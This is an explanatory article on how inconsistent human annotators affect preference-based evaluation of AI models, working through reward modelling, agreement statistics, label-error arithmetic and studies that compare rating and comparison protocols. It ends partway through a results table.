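# Can preference-based alignment evaluations be trusted when annotators are inconsistent?

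## How human judgements become scores for AI models

Preference-based evaluation measures AI models by showing people answers, recording which ones they like better and turning those choices into numbers. Companies and research groups use it because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as tactful advice to a worried tenant or a refusal that isn't too curt, can't be checked against an answer key. Much of the evidence that a model is "aligned" comes from this kind of evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and used the preferences of hired labellers as its main metric.

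Annotators are the people who make these judgements, whether paid workers, experts or ordinary users. They are not consistent with one another or with themselves. How much this matters depends on how their choices are converted into scores.

### From the screen to the label

Suppose a tenant asks a model, "My landlord is keeping my deposit over a carpet stain. What can I do?" The model writes two answers, and an annotator reads both. Answer A gives four short steps, beginning with a request for an itemised bill. Answer B is twice as long, opens with sympathy, explains what counts as ordinary wear and suggests seeing a lawyer.

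The protocol determines what the annotator can express. It covers everything about how the judgement is requested: the question, the scale, whether a tie is allowed, the order of the answers and the medium. Under a rating protocol, the annotator scores each answer alone, say from 1 to 7. Under a comparison protocol, the annotator sees two answers together and picks one or declares a tie. (Some papers call comparisons "rankings".) Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two comparison scales, a five-point one that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point one from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who finds the answers equally good must still favour one.

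Most of this detail disappears before training. Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight-point scale to a binary label, as others have done. If the annotator thought A was slightly better, the stored preference pair contains the tenant's prompt, A as the "chosen" answer and B as the "rejected" one. The record would be the same if the annotator had found B useless. The label records only which answer the annotator judged better, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

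Researchers also derive preference pairs from rankings and ratings. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields six pairs from a ranking of four and 36 from a ranking of nine. Those 36 pairs reflect one person's view of one prompt, so they should not be counted as 36 independent opinions. Some datasets start from ratings, and their builders pair the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, so a preference pair can exist without anyone having compared the two answers.

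### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a single number that stands for human approval. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out a score instead of text. To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that sports analysts use to rank teams. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

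P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

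Training runs the formula backwards. The scores are unknown, the choices are known, and the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe this as the standard recipe and use it for the reward models they train. With the scores above and a label for A, the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator clicked B, it would be 1.31, and the push on the two scores would be nearly three times as strong, in the opposite direction. A surprising label therefore moves the model more than an expected one, whether the surprise comes from a real insight or a slip of the mouse.

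If 100 annotators judge the same pair, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B, the total loss is lowest when the score difference is almost exactly 1. The Bradley–Terry model converts this split into a distance between scores, but it doesn't distinguish between the ways the split can arise. Each of the 100 people might lean towards A and pick it about three times in four, or 73 might always want brevity and 27 always want sympathy. The fitted difference is the same in both cases, though in the second no single tenant's adviser suits everyone.

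Real training sets seldom hold 100 labels for a pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that a given answer is typically compared with just one other answer, once. That is too few comparisons to estimate each answer's score separately. The reward model has to be fitted across answers with similar features, so its score for our tenant's answer A depends on labels that other annotators gave to other short, practical answers. In the slides of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length as factors in such a score, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they worked in.

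The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to one prompt, and the one with the highest score is kept. This method requires no further training of the language model and depends only on the order of the scores.

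### The published numbers

Three kinds of figure come out of this machinery, and it is their trustworthiness that is in dispute.

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one in preference pairs that already have labels. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored models this way, with random guessing at 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not matter, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 earn the same credit as 0.51 and 0.50. Any errors in the labels affect the result, because a reward model loses the point when it correctly disagrees with a wrong label.

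Some accuracy figures come from choices among more than two answers. In most of *RewardBench 2*, the reward model must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%, and a score of 70% is not equivalent to 70% on pairs, where guessing scores 50%. Malik and colleagues built the test around correctness because they consider pairwise preference labels subjective. One part covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

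A language model can be scored by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. LLM judges are cheap and fast, and their users usually defend them by citing how closely their verdicts match human ones.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which the tested model and a fixed reference model both answer 805 instructions. An LLM judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. A model that scores 60% may be slightly ahead on nearly every instruction, or clearly ahead on six in ten and clearly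 behind on the rest. The score also applies only to that reference model, those instructions and that judge.

A leaderboard combines many such contests into one scale, again using the Bradley–Terry model, but now the players are whole language models and each gets one score for everything it writes. Arena states in its *FAQ* that it uses this method to turn the public's votes between anonymous models into rankings. The scores look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000, which doesn't affect the predictions. Data are far more plentiful than for a reward model. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. That many votes can give a very precise average, but that doesn't mean the average measures something worth knowing.

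### Three kinds of inconsistency

In the tenant example, one annotator prefers the four short steps and another prefers the longer, sympathetic answer. This inconsistency between annotators can arise in two ways. One of them may have misread an answer or clicked carelessly, in which case the label is noise because it differs from what that person, or a more careful one, would settle on. Alternatively, both may have read carefully but want different things from advice, in which case neither has made a mistake and the disagreement is a diverging preference.

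An annotator is inconsistent with their own earlier judgement if they see the same pair of answers again, say a week later, and pick the other one. Test–retest consistency is the share of repeated judgements that match the original ones. Measuring it requires paying annotators to judge the same items twice, which yields no new items.

An annotator is inconsistent between protocols when their judgement changes with how the question is asked. For example, an annotator might give A a 5 and B a 6 when scoring answers one at a time, then choose A when the two appear side by side. Removing the tie option, putting B first or asking "which is more helpful?" instead of "which would you rather receive?" could have a similar effect. The annotator may still answer the same way every time under each protocol, in which case repeating either one would not reveal the inconsistency.

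If each pair in a dataset is labelled only once, by one person under one protocol, the data can't show whether that person would repeat the label, or whether another person or protocol would produce a different one.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. If they match on 75 of 100 items, raw agreement is 75%. This overstates how consistent their judgements are, because some matches would happen by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates this with observers who each toss a coin instead of looking. Two people tossing fair coins agree half the time.

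Cohen's kappa removes that share:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For our two annotators, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.5, so they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is common. If two annotators each label 90 in 100 answers harmless and the rest harmful, they would agree 82% of the time even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17, even though it is higher than the 75% above. Adding a tie option also changes chance agreement, which is one third when three labels are equally common. Raw agreement percentages from different protocols are therefore a poor basis for comparison.

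Exact matches are too strict a test for ratings on a scale, because a 5 and a 6 are nearly the same opinion. Researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences in quality between the answers, rather than from some annotators being harsher and everyone being somewhat inconsistent. If the answers account for 60% of the variation, the intraclass correlation is 0.6. Versions of the measure differ on whether constant harshness counts as disagreement. A version that ignores it treats an annotator who always marks one point lower than the others as agreeing perfectly.

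These statistics work equally well for comparing one annotator's first and second passes over the same items. They all also depend on how difficult the items are. Sun and colleagues build their theory on the reasonable assumption that annotators err more often when two answers are close in quality. The same annotators will therefore appear more consistent on easy pairs than on two polished answers from leading models, and a low kappa may be due more to the pairs than to the annotators.

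### Reliability, validity and what the pipeline assumes

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to measure. An oven thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too low is reliable but not valid. One whose readings vary randomly around the true temperature is unreliable, but the average of fifty readings would be close to right.

Agreement statistics measure reliability. If every annotator mistakes length for quality, they will strongly agree on answer B in the tenant example, kappa will be high, and the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

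*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the procedure: that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. These assumptions are reasonable when one answer is plainly better and everyone understands the question in the same way. They are less reasonable for questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

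The assumption that a preference exists is the least obvious of the three. Annotators have to choose an answer even if they have no view, and some form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices are harmless when people are weighing real considerations, because someone who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model is designed for weak preferences. They disagree where there was no preference to begin with, and where the choice follows the wording or order of the answers, because the reward model then learns features of the questionnaire.

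The task can also fail to capture a preference that does exist. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third immediately practical. Each may be completely consistent, so retesting them would not reveal the difference. The annotator is also often not the person who needed help and has nothing at stake in the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had not written the prompts and could misunderstand what a user wanted.

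As labels accumulate, averaging cancels out errors that are equally likely in either direction. It doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, however many annotators there are. When annotators' preferences differ, the average depends on the mix of people asked.

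## OpenAI's summarisation labels and the arithmetic of random error

If annotators' mistakes are random, we can calculate how often each annotator is wrong from how often two of them agree, and then estimate how far a win rate or an accuracy score is likely to be off. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports enough of OpenAI's labelling checks to try the calculation and to see where it fails. The project is old by the field's standards. It came two years before InstructGPT, and its models wrote only short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts.

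### The labelling checks of 2020

Labellers read a post and two summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers used their own judgement as the standard for a good summary, and hired labellers because they could not make some 65,000 comparisons themselves. They therefore measured a labeller's accuracy by agreement with the researchers. During training, labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest.

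Most pairs received a single label, but 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so the team could compare answers. The agreement rates exclude pairs on which a labeller expressed no preference, so chance agreement is 50%.

On the training labels, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. The researchers were no more consistent among themselves, agreeing on about 65% of the hardest pairs (two summaries sampled from the same trained model) and about 80% of the easiest (a model's summary and a human-written one). On comparisons they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

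One disputed pair of summaries concerned a bride-to-be who feared that shopping for a dress without her mother would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Summary A said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. Summary B was accurate but missed most of what troubled her. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. Arguably, none of the seven made a mistake, but the arithmetic below must count at least three of them as wrong.

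The team tried two remedies, majority voting and filtering. On pairs with enough labels, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. OpenAI still usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth keeping, and excluding labellers with poor agreement rates did not help.

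### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, and that each label is wrong with probability e, whoever gives it and whichever answer is better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, use the same model of error when they flip labels at random to test reward models. If model A truly gives the better answer on a share w of prompts, annotators will prefer A when it is better and they are right, or when it is worse and they are wrong:

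observed win rate = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(w − 1/2)

With e at 16%, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56.8%, and 55% appears as 53.4%. Every win rate's distance from 50% shrinks by the same factor, 0.68, so the ranking of models stays the same as long as e is below one half. Collecting more labels averages out the noise only in the sense that it makes the 56.8% more precise; it doesn't bring the estimate back to 60%.

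Nobody has the true answers, so e has to come from agreement. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to

1 − 2e = √(2 × agreement − 1)

At 73% agreement, the error rate is about 16%, and a win rate's measured distance from 50% is √0.46, or 0.68, times its true distance. At 63% agreement, the error rate is about 25% and the factor is 0.51, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%.

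The same error rates limit the measured accuracy of any reward model or LLM judge. A predictor that always picked the better answer would match a single human label only when that label was right, so its measured accuracy would be 1 − e, or about 84% in the first case and 75% in the second. For an imperfect predictor, label errors multiply the distance between its accuracy and 50% by 1 − 2e, just as they do for a win rate.

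This ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because two people's errors reduce agreement, while only one person's errors reduce the predictor's score. An automated judge can therefore match individual annotators more often than they match each other without being unusually good. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, annotators agreed on 59.1% of 154 shared pairs, while an automated judge matched 72.4% of decisive human labels. The formula puts the ceiling at 71%, which taken literally would mean that the judge made no errors and exceeded the ceiling by chance. But 154 pairs are too few to support that conclusion, because the agreement rate has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 58% to 79%.

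### Testing the formula on OpenAI's own data

The majority votes can be used to check the random-error model. If labellers agree with each other 72% of the time, each labeller's error rate, e, is about 17%. A majority vote of three is wrong when at least two labellers are wrong, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 7.5%. If a researcher errs as often as a labeller, the researcher and the majority should agree 0.925 × 0.83 + 0.075 × 0.17 of the time, or about 78%, which is close to the 77% OpenAI observed.

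The formula fits another set of figures even better. On pairs of summaries from one of OpenAI's smaller models, labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that one labeller will agree with the majority of three others 74.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report the same figure for majorities of three or more.

These successes don't show that the error rate is the same for every pair, because a wide spread of error rates can produce the same majority-vote results. Suppose labellers agree on 61% of the harder half of the pairs and 83% of the easier half. Average agreement is again 72%, and the predicted agreement between a researcher and a majority of three is 77%, exactly what OpenAI found. The results do rule out the extreme case in which 44% of pairs are obvious and labellers choose at random on the rest, since voting would then not improve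 agreement at all.

The agreement rates by difficulty are harder to reconcile with a single error rate e. Researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest pairs, which implies an error rate of 23%, and on 80% of the easiest, which implies 11%.

Labellers also agreed with researchers more often than members of either group agreed with each other. On pairs from that same smaller model, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labellers with each other about 69%. If all errors were independent, agreement between a labeller and a researcher would have to fall between these two figures, at about 71%, but it was 77%. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, since the researchers' figure has a standard error of four points. Labellers may also have learned the tastes of the particular researchers who gave them feedback, and pairs with two labels from the same group may have been harder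 than the rest.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that errors are equally common on all items, equally likely in both directions and independent between annotators. Each assumption supports a different part of the result.

Newer data confirm that error rates differ between items. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts compare research reports written by AI systems. The experts agreed 55.3% of the time on reports from the two best systems, which were close in quality, and 73.1% of the time on reports from the best and the worst. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They kept the same preference for 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes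 this pattern in its simulated annotators, who flip close pairs more often than clear ones.

When difficulty varies between pairs, the formula understates the average error and overstates the ceiling. Agreement of 73% could come from a mix of 46% obvious pairs and 54% on which annotators choose at random. A perfect predictor would then match only 73% of labels. The true ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

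Annotator errors can also reverse the ranking of two models when the error rate differs between them. Suppose model A truly beats a reference model on 60% of prompts, and model B beats it on 58%. If annotators err on 25% of A's comparisons because its answers closely resemble the reference's, but on only 10% of B's, A's observed win rate is 55% and B's is 56.4%.

Errors that favour one side do more damage than random errors. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other labellers which version was better. The second group preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when the edit had made the summary longer, but only 76.2% when it had made it shorter. The edits that added length may have been better, but if all the edits were real improvements, the labellers missed 24% of those that shortened a summary and 11% of those that lengthened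 one. At these error rates, a terse model that is truly better than a wordy one on 52% of prompts would have an observed win rate of 45%. The wordy model would appear to be better, and collecting more labels would only make that wrong result look more certain.

If annotators share their errors, the shrinkage formula still works, because it needs only the error rate of the individual label. But that rate can no longer be inferred from agreement. Shared mistakes raise agreement just as shared correct answers do, so the implied e is too low and majority votes help less than predicted. A reward model that has learned the shared mistake can also score above the ceiling. The 95% agreement among OpenAI's researchers after discussion would imply an error rate below 3%, but they had conferred, and we can't tell from the figure whether they had corrected slips or persuaded one another.

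*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical method from 1979 that addresses part of this problem. It estimates the true labels together with each annotator's reliability, and so separates an individual's systematic bias from random error. Such methods rely on consensus, so a bias shared by all the annotators ends up in the estimated true labels.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same answers from six models. On 2,885 items where each group was internally unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet they produced identical rankings of the models. This supports the formula less than it appears to, because changing the group of annotators typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, and most of the six models were further apart than that. Jha calculates that the change has a 28%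 chance of displacing at least one model on a leaderboard of six, and an 86% chance on a leaderboard of ten spread over the same range. The two groups also disagreed about as often on closely matched models as on widely separated ones, which complicates the account of difficulty.

### Agreement rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects report agreement rates from 55% to nearly 80%, and much of the difference comes from how they calculate agreement. The examples below include experts' judgements of professional work in OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), general-purpose preference data in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and preferences across several media in *Omni-Reward* (2025). *TaP* (2025) presents a way to generate preference data automatically, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tests LLM judges against people. Some projects report Krippendorff's alpha,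 a relative of kappa that can handle any number of annotators.

| Source | Reported agreement between annotators | How the figure came about |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | 300 randomly chosen samples |
| *GDPval* | 70.8% | half credit for a tie against a choice |
| *ReFigBench* | 59.1% | 154 shared pairs |
| Hwang and colleagues | 55.0% | no credit for a tie against a choice |
| Wang and colleagues | weighted kappa 0.89 | after removal of outlying labels and disputed samples |
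| *Omni-Reward* | alpha 0.70 | project removed 15% of samples for lack of consensus |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | alpha 0.47 | ties included, one of six annotators left out |

Much of the spread in agreement rates comes from how ties are scored. If A, B and a tie are equally common, giving half credit when only one of two annotators picks a tie raises chance agreement from one third to 56%. On that assumption, the experts in *GDPval* and those in Hwang and colleagues' study were both about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, although their published rates are 16 points apart.

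Hwang and colleagues report that treating ties more leniently raises their own agreement figure from 55.0% to 82.9%. They describe this as half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would raise the figure only to 77.5%, so they must have used some other rule. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between one annotator who called a tie and another who picked a side. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The flipping model doesn't account for ties, and calling a close pair a tie is hardly the same error as picking the worse answer.

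Cleaning the data also raises the published agreement figures. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per sample, kept the three that agreed most and discarded samples where even those three differed widely. They calculated their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, on the labels that remained. Putting it into the formula would give a very low error rate for annotators whose most discordant answers had been removed.

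## Ratings against comparisons in the UCLA experiment

Calculating an error rate from agreement assumes that annotators would make the same judgement under any protocol. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this assumption in *Peering Through Preferences* at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers, trained a reward model on each kind of label, and evaluated the results under both protocols.

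Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. Under both protocols, they were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgement. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, supplied most of the labels, with 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also judged 500 of the pairs, with four people for each comparison and four for each rating.

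To compare the two protocols, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences. An answer that scored 5 beat one that scored 4, and equal scores counted as a tie. The human results pool the labels of three of the four annotators on each item.

### The 500 human pairs

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
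| Ratings: answer 1 better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: answer 2 better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | |

Ratings and comparisons produced the same result on 40.6% of pairs, the sum of the diagonal. On 45.0%, one protocol produced a tie and the other a choice. The remaining 14.2% were reversals, in which the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison favoured the other. Only 41.5% of pairs had a winner under both protocols, and about a third of those were reversals.

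The totals in the margins give the rate of agreement expected by chance:

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

Kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.11. With 500 pairs, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 0.05 to 0.18. Knowing which answer got the higher rating helps only a little in predicting which one people will choose.

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* reports that ratings and comparisons disagreed 60% of the time for both human and AI annotators. In three quarters of the human annotators' disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other a choice, so their ratings and comparisons directly contradicted each other in far fewer than six of every ten pairs.

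One of the reversals may show why ratings and comparisons disagree. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and 15 to 30 words. Neither answer contained a blank. Answer 1 asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. Answer 2 told a rambling story about sharing the juice and then gave away the solution. Three people rated answer 1 at 4, 4 and 5, and answer 2 at 2, 1 and 2, mostly because answer 2 broke so many of the rules. Of the three who compared the answers, two chose answer 2. One of them preferred it because it made a riddle of the task and answer 1 was "kind of boring in comparison".

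Bansal and colleagues conclude that annotators attend to different qualities under the two protocols. That fits this example, where the raters checked each answer against the instructions and the comparers looked at how the answers differed. But it isn't clear that each protocol consistently favours the same qualities. According to the abstract, raters favoured denser answers and comparers favoured accuracy, the opposite of what happened here. In another published example, the raters gave one answer 6, 7 and 5 and the other 7, 6 and 7, while the comparers preferred the first by two votes to one. One changed vote would have removed that reversal.

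### Different questions or different people

Thirteen people did the rating and a different 13 did the comparing, so the table mixes the effect of the protocol with ordinary disagreement between people. To separate the two effects, the team could have had a second group repeat one of the protocols and counted how often the two groups differed.

They did something close to this for the comparison protocol, checking the majority verdict of three annotators against a fourth person's and giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. So changing both the protocol and the people produced no more disagreement than changing only the people.

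This makes the 60% figure a poor estimate of how much the protocol matters, but it doesn't rule out a protocol effect. The ratings and the comparisons in the table each pool three people's labels, and pooled labels are steadier than one person's. If the protocol made no difference, the two pooled labels should have matched each other more often than a pooled label matches a single annotator.

Ordinary variation between raters could also easily have produced many of the reversals. A fourth rater's score differed from the pooled score of the other three by an average of 1.08 points. In the reversed pairs, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 points in pairs where both protocols picked the same winner.

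Bansal and colleagues offer two further checks. They repeatedly redrew the three annotators from the four available, and the inconsistency rate varied with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The overall rate is therefore stable, but the redrawing never moved anyone from one protocol to the other. They also tried a hybrid in which annotators saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these scores differed from those implied by the one-at-a-time ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the second answer may have changed how annotators used the scale, or a fresh set of one-at-a-time ratings might have differed just as much. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the original rating task.

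GPT-3.5 judged under both protocols, so a change of annotators can't explain its inconsistency. Its verdicts under the two protocols matched on 42.0% of 42,000 pairs and reversed on 8.9%. Its kappa was 0.06, even lower than the human figure. In the comparisons, GPT-3.5 had to choose one answer. The team ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and recorded a tie when the verdict changed, which made 47.1% of the pairs ties. These ties reflect the model's sensitivity to order, which has little to do with whether it would have scored the answers equally.

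*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the kind of study needed to follow up on the UCLA table, in which the same people used both protocols. Thirty-three graduate students rated and compared answers to 720 prompts from Anthropic's data, at different times and with the items reshuffled. Two students judged each item.

| What changed between the two labels | Same verdict | Opposite winners | Weighted kappa |
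|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol only (same person) | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Person only, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Person only, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |

Switching between ratings and comparisons changed a student's verdict nearly as often as giving the item to another student did. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the two tasks may measure different things. But no student repeated the same task, so the 40% of verdicts that changed include any that would have changed anyway. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that this share could be large.

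The students also disagreed about different items under each protocol. Only about a quarter of the strongly contested items were the same under both, which suggests that few pairs are inherently ambiguous. Some of the difference must be due to chance, since two annotators per item give only a rough idea of how contested it is.

### What a tie means

Most disagreement in these studies is about whether there is a winner. Cases where one judgment is a tie and the other picks a winner make up 76% of the human mismatches in the UCLA table and 70% of the mismatches in which a student's own verdict changed between protocols. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, from November 2026, reports 63% for different people working under a single protocol, so the problem doesn't depend on switching between ratings and comparisons.

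The two protocols produce ties differently, which is part of the problem. The UCLA comparison screen labelled the option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which discouraged ties and combined two different opinions in one button. The rating screen had no such warning because a tie arose only when two separate scores matched. In their check on agreement between raters, Bansal and colleagues averaged three people's scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. If they did the same for the table, a smaller difference could produce a winner where a larger one produced a tie. For example, averages of 5.33 and 4.67 would both round to 5, while 5.67 and 5.33 would round to 6 and 5.

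A finer rating scale would have produced fewer ties, and a comparison screen without the warning would probably have produced more. The difference between 40.8% ties under ratings and 30.9% under comparisons therefore reflects both the design of the screens and what people thought of the answers.

How an analyst scores ties can then make the same results look alarming or reassuring. For the human UCLA data:

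| Rule for ties | Agreement between protocols |
|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 41% |
| Half credit for a tie against a choice | 63% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 66% |
| A tie agrees with anything | 86% |

None of these rules is wrong in general. If the labels will train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, ties drop out and 66% is the relevant figure, though it describes only two fifths of the pairs. If the aim is to learn whether people think two models are equally good, a tie is itself a finding, and the strict figure is the fairest.

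Researchers seldom know what their annotators meant by a tie. Annotators may have found both answers excellent, found both useless, seen advantages on each side, or been unable to tell which was better. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* acknowledges that its annotators were not asked. A written reason for every pair would have shown how each annotator decided what counted as a tie, but that was too much to expect of unpaid volunteers.

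Researchers know the right number of ties only when they build the pairs to be equal. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using answers that followed the same formatting rules equally well but differed in style. LLM judges gave both answers the same score 85 to 93% of the time when rating them separately, but called a tie only 2 to 7% of the time when comparing them.

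### Which model wins under which protocol

The UCLA team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Annotators judged these selections, and ordinary Alpaca answers, against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A tie counted as half a point.

Under the comparison protocol, plain Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9%. Selecting responses with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and selecting with the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2. Under the rating protocol, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one. A developer who evaluated only with comparisons would have concluded that comparisons make much better training data, while evaluating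 only with ratings would have given little reason to prefer either.

Bansal and colleagues call this evaluation inconsistency and say that each evaluation protocol favours the model trained on the same kind of feedback. The human results support only part of that claim. The comparison-trained model lost its lead under ratings, but the ratings-trained model did not clearly overtake it. With 553 instructions and one worker per judgement, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 to 4 points, depending on the number of ties, and a difference between two win rates has a margin of 5 to 6. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead under comparisons is therefore borderline, and its 0.7-point deficit under ratings is well within the margin of error.

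Even the claim that the lead depends on the protocol is uncertain. The lead changed by 6.6 points between protocols, but the margin of error on that change is 7 to 8 points if the four win rates are independent. The true margin may be somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same instructions. Ties can't explain much of the change. If ties were as common here as in the 500 pairs, the extra ties under ratings would have shrunk a gain of 11.2 points to about 9.6, not to 4.3.

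Further experiments with GPT-3.5 as the judge show stronger signs of a reversal. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead in win rate over the ratings-trained model, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead under comparisons | Lead under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 (main result) | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected answers | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
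| Best-of-64 with a different reward model | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted into preference pairs | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |

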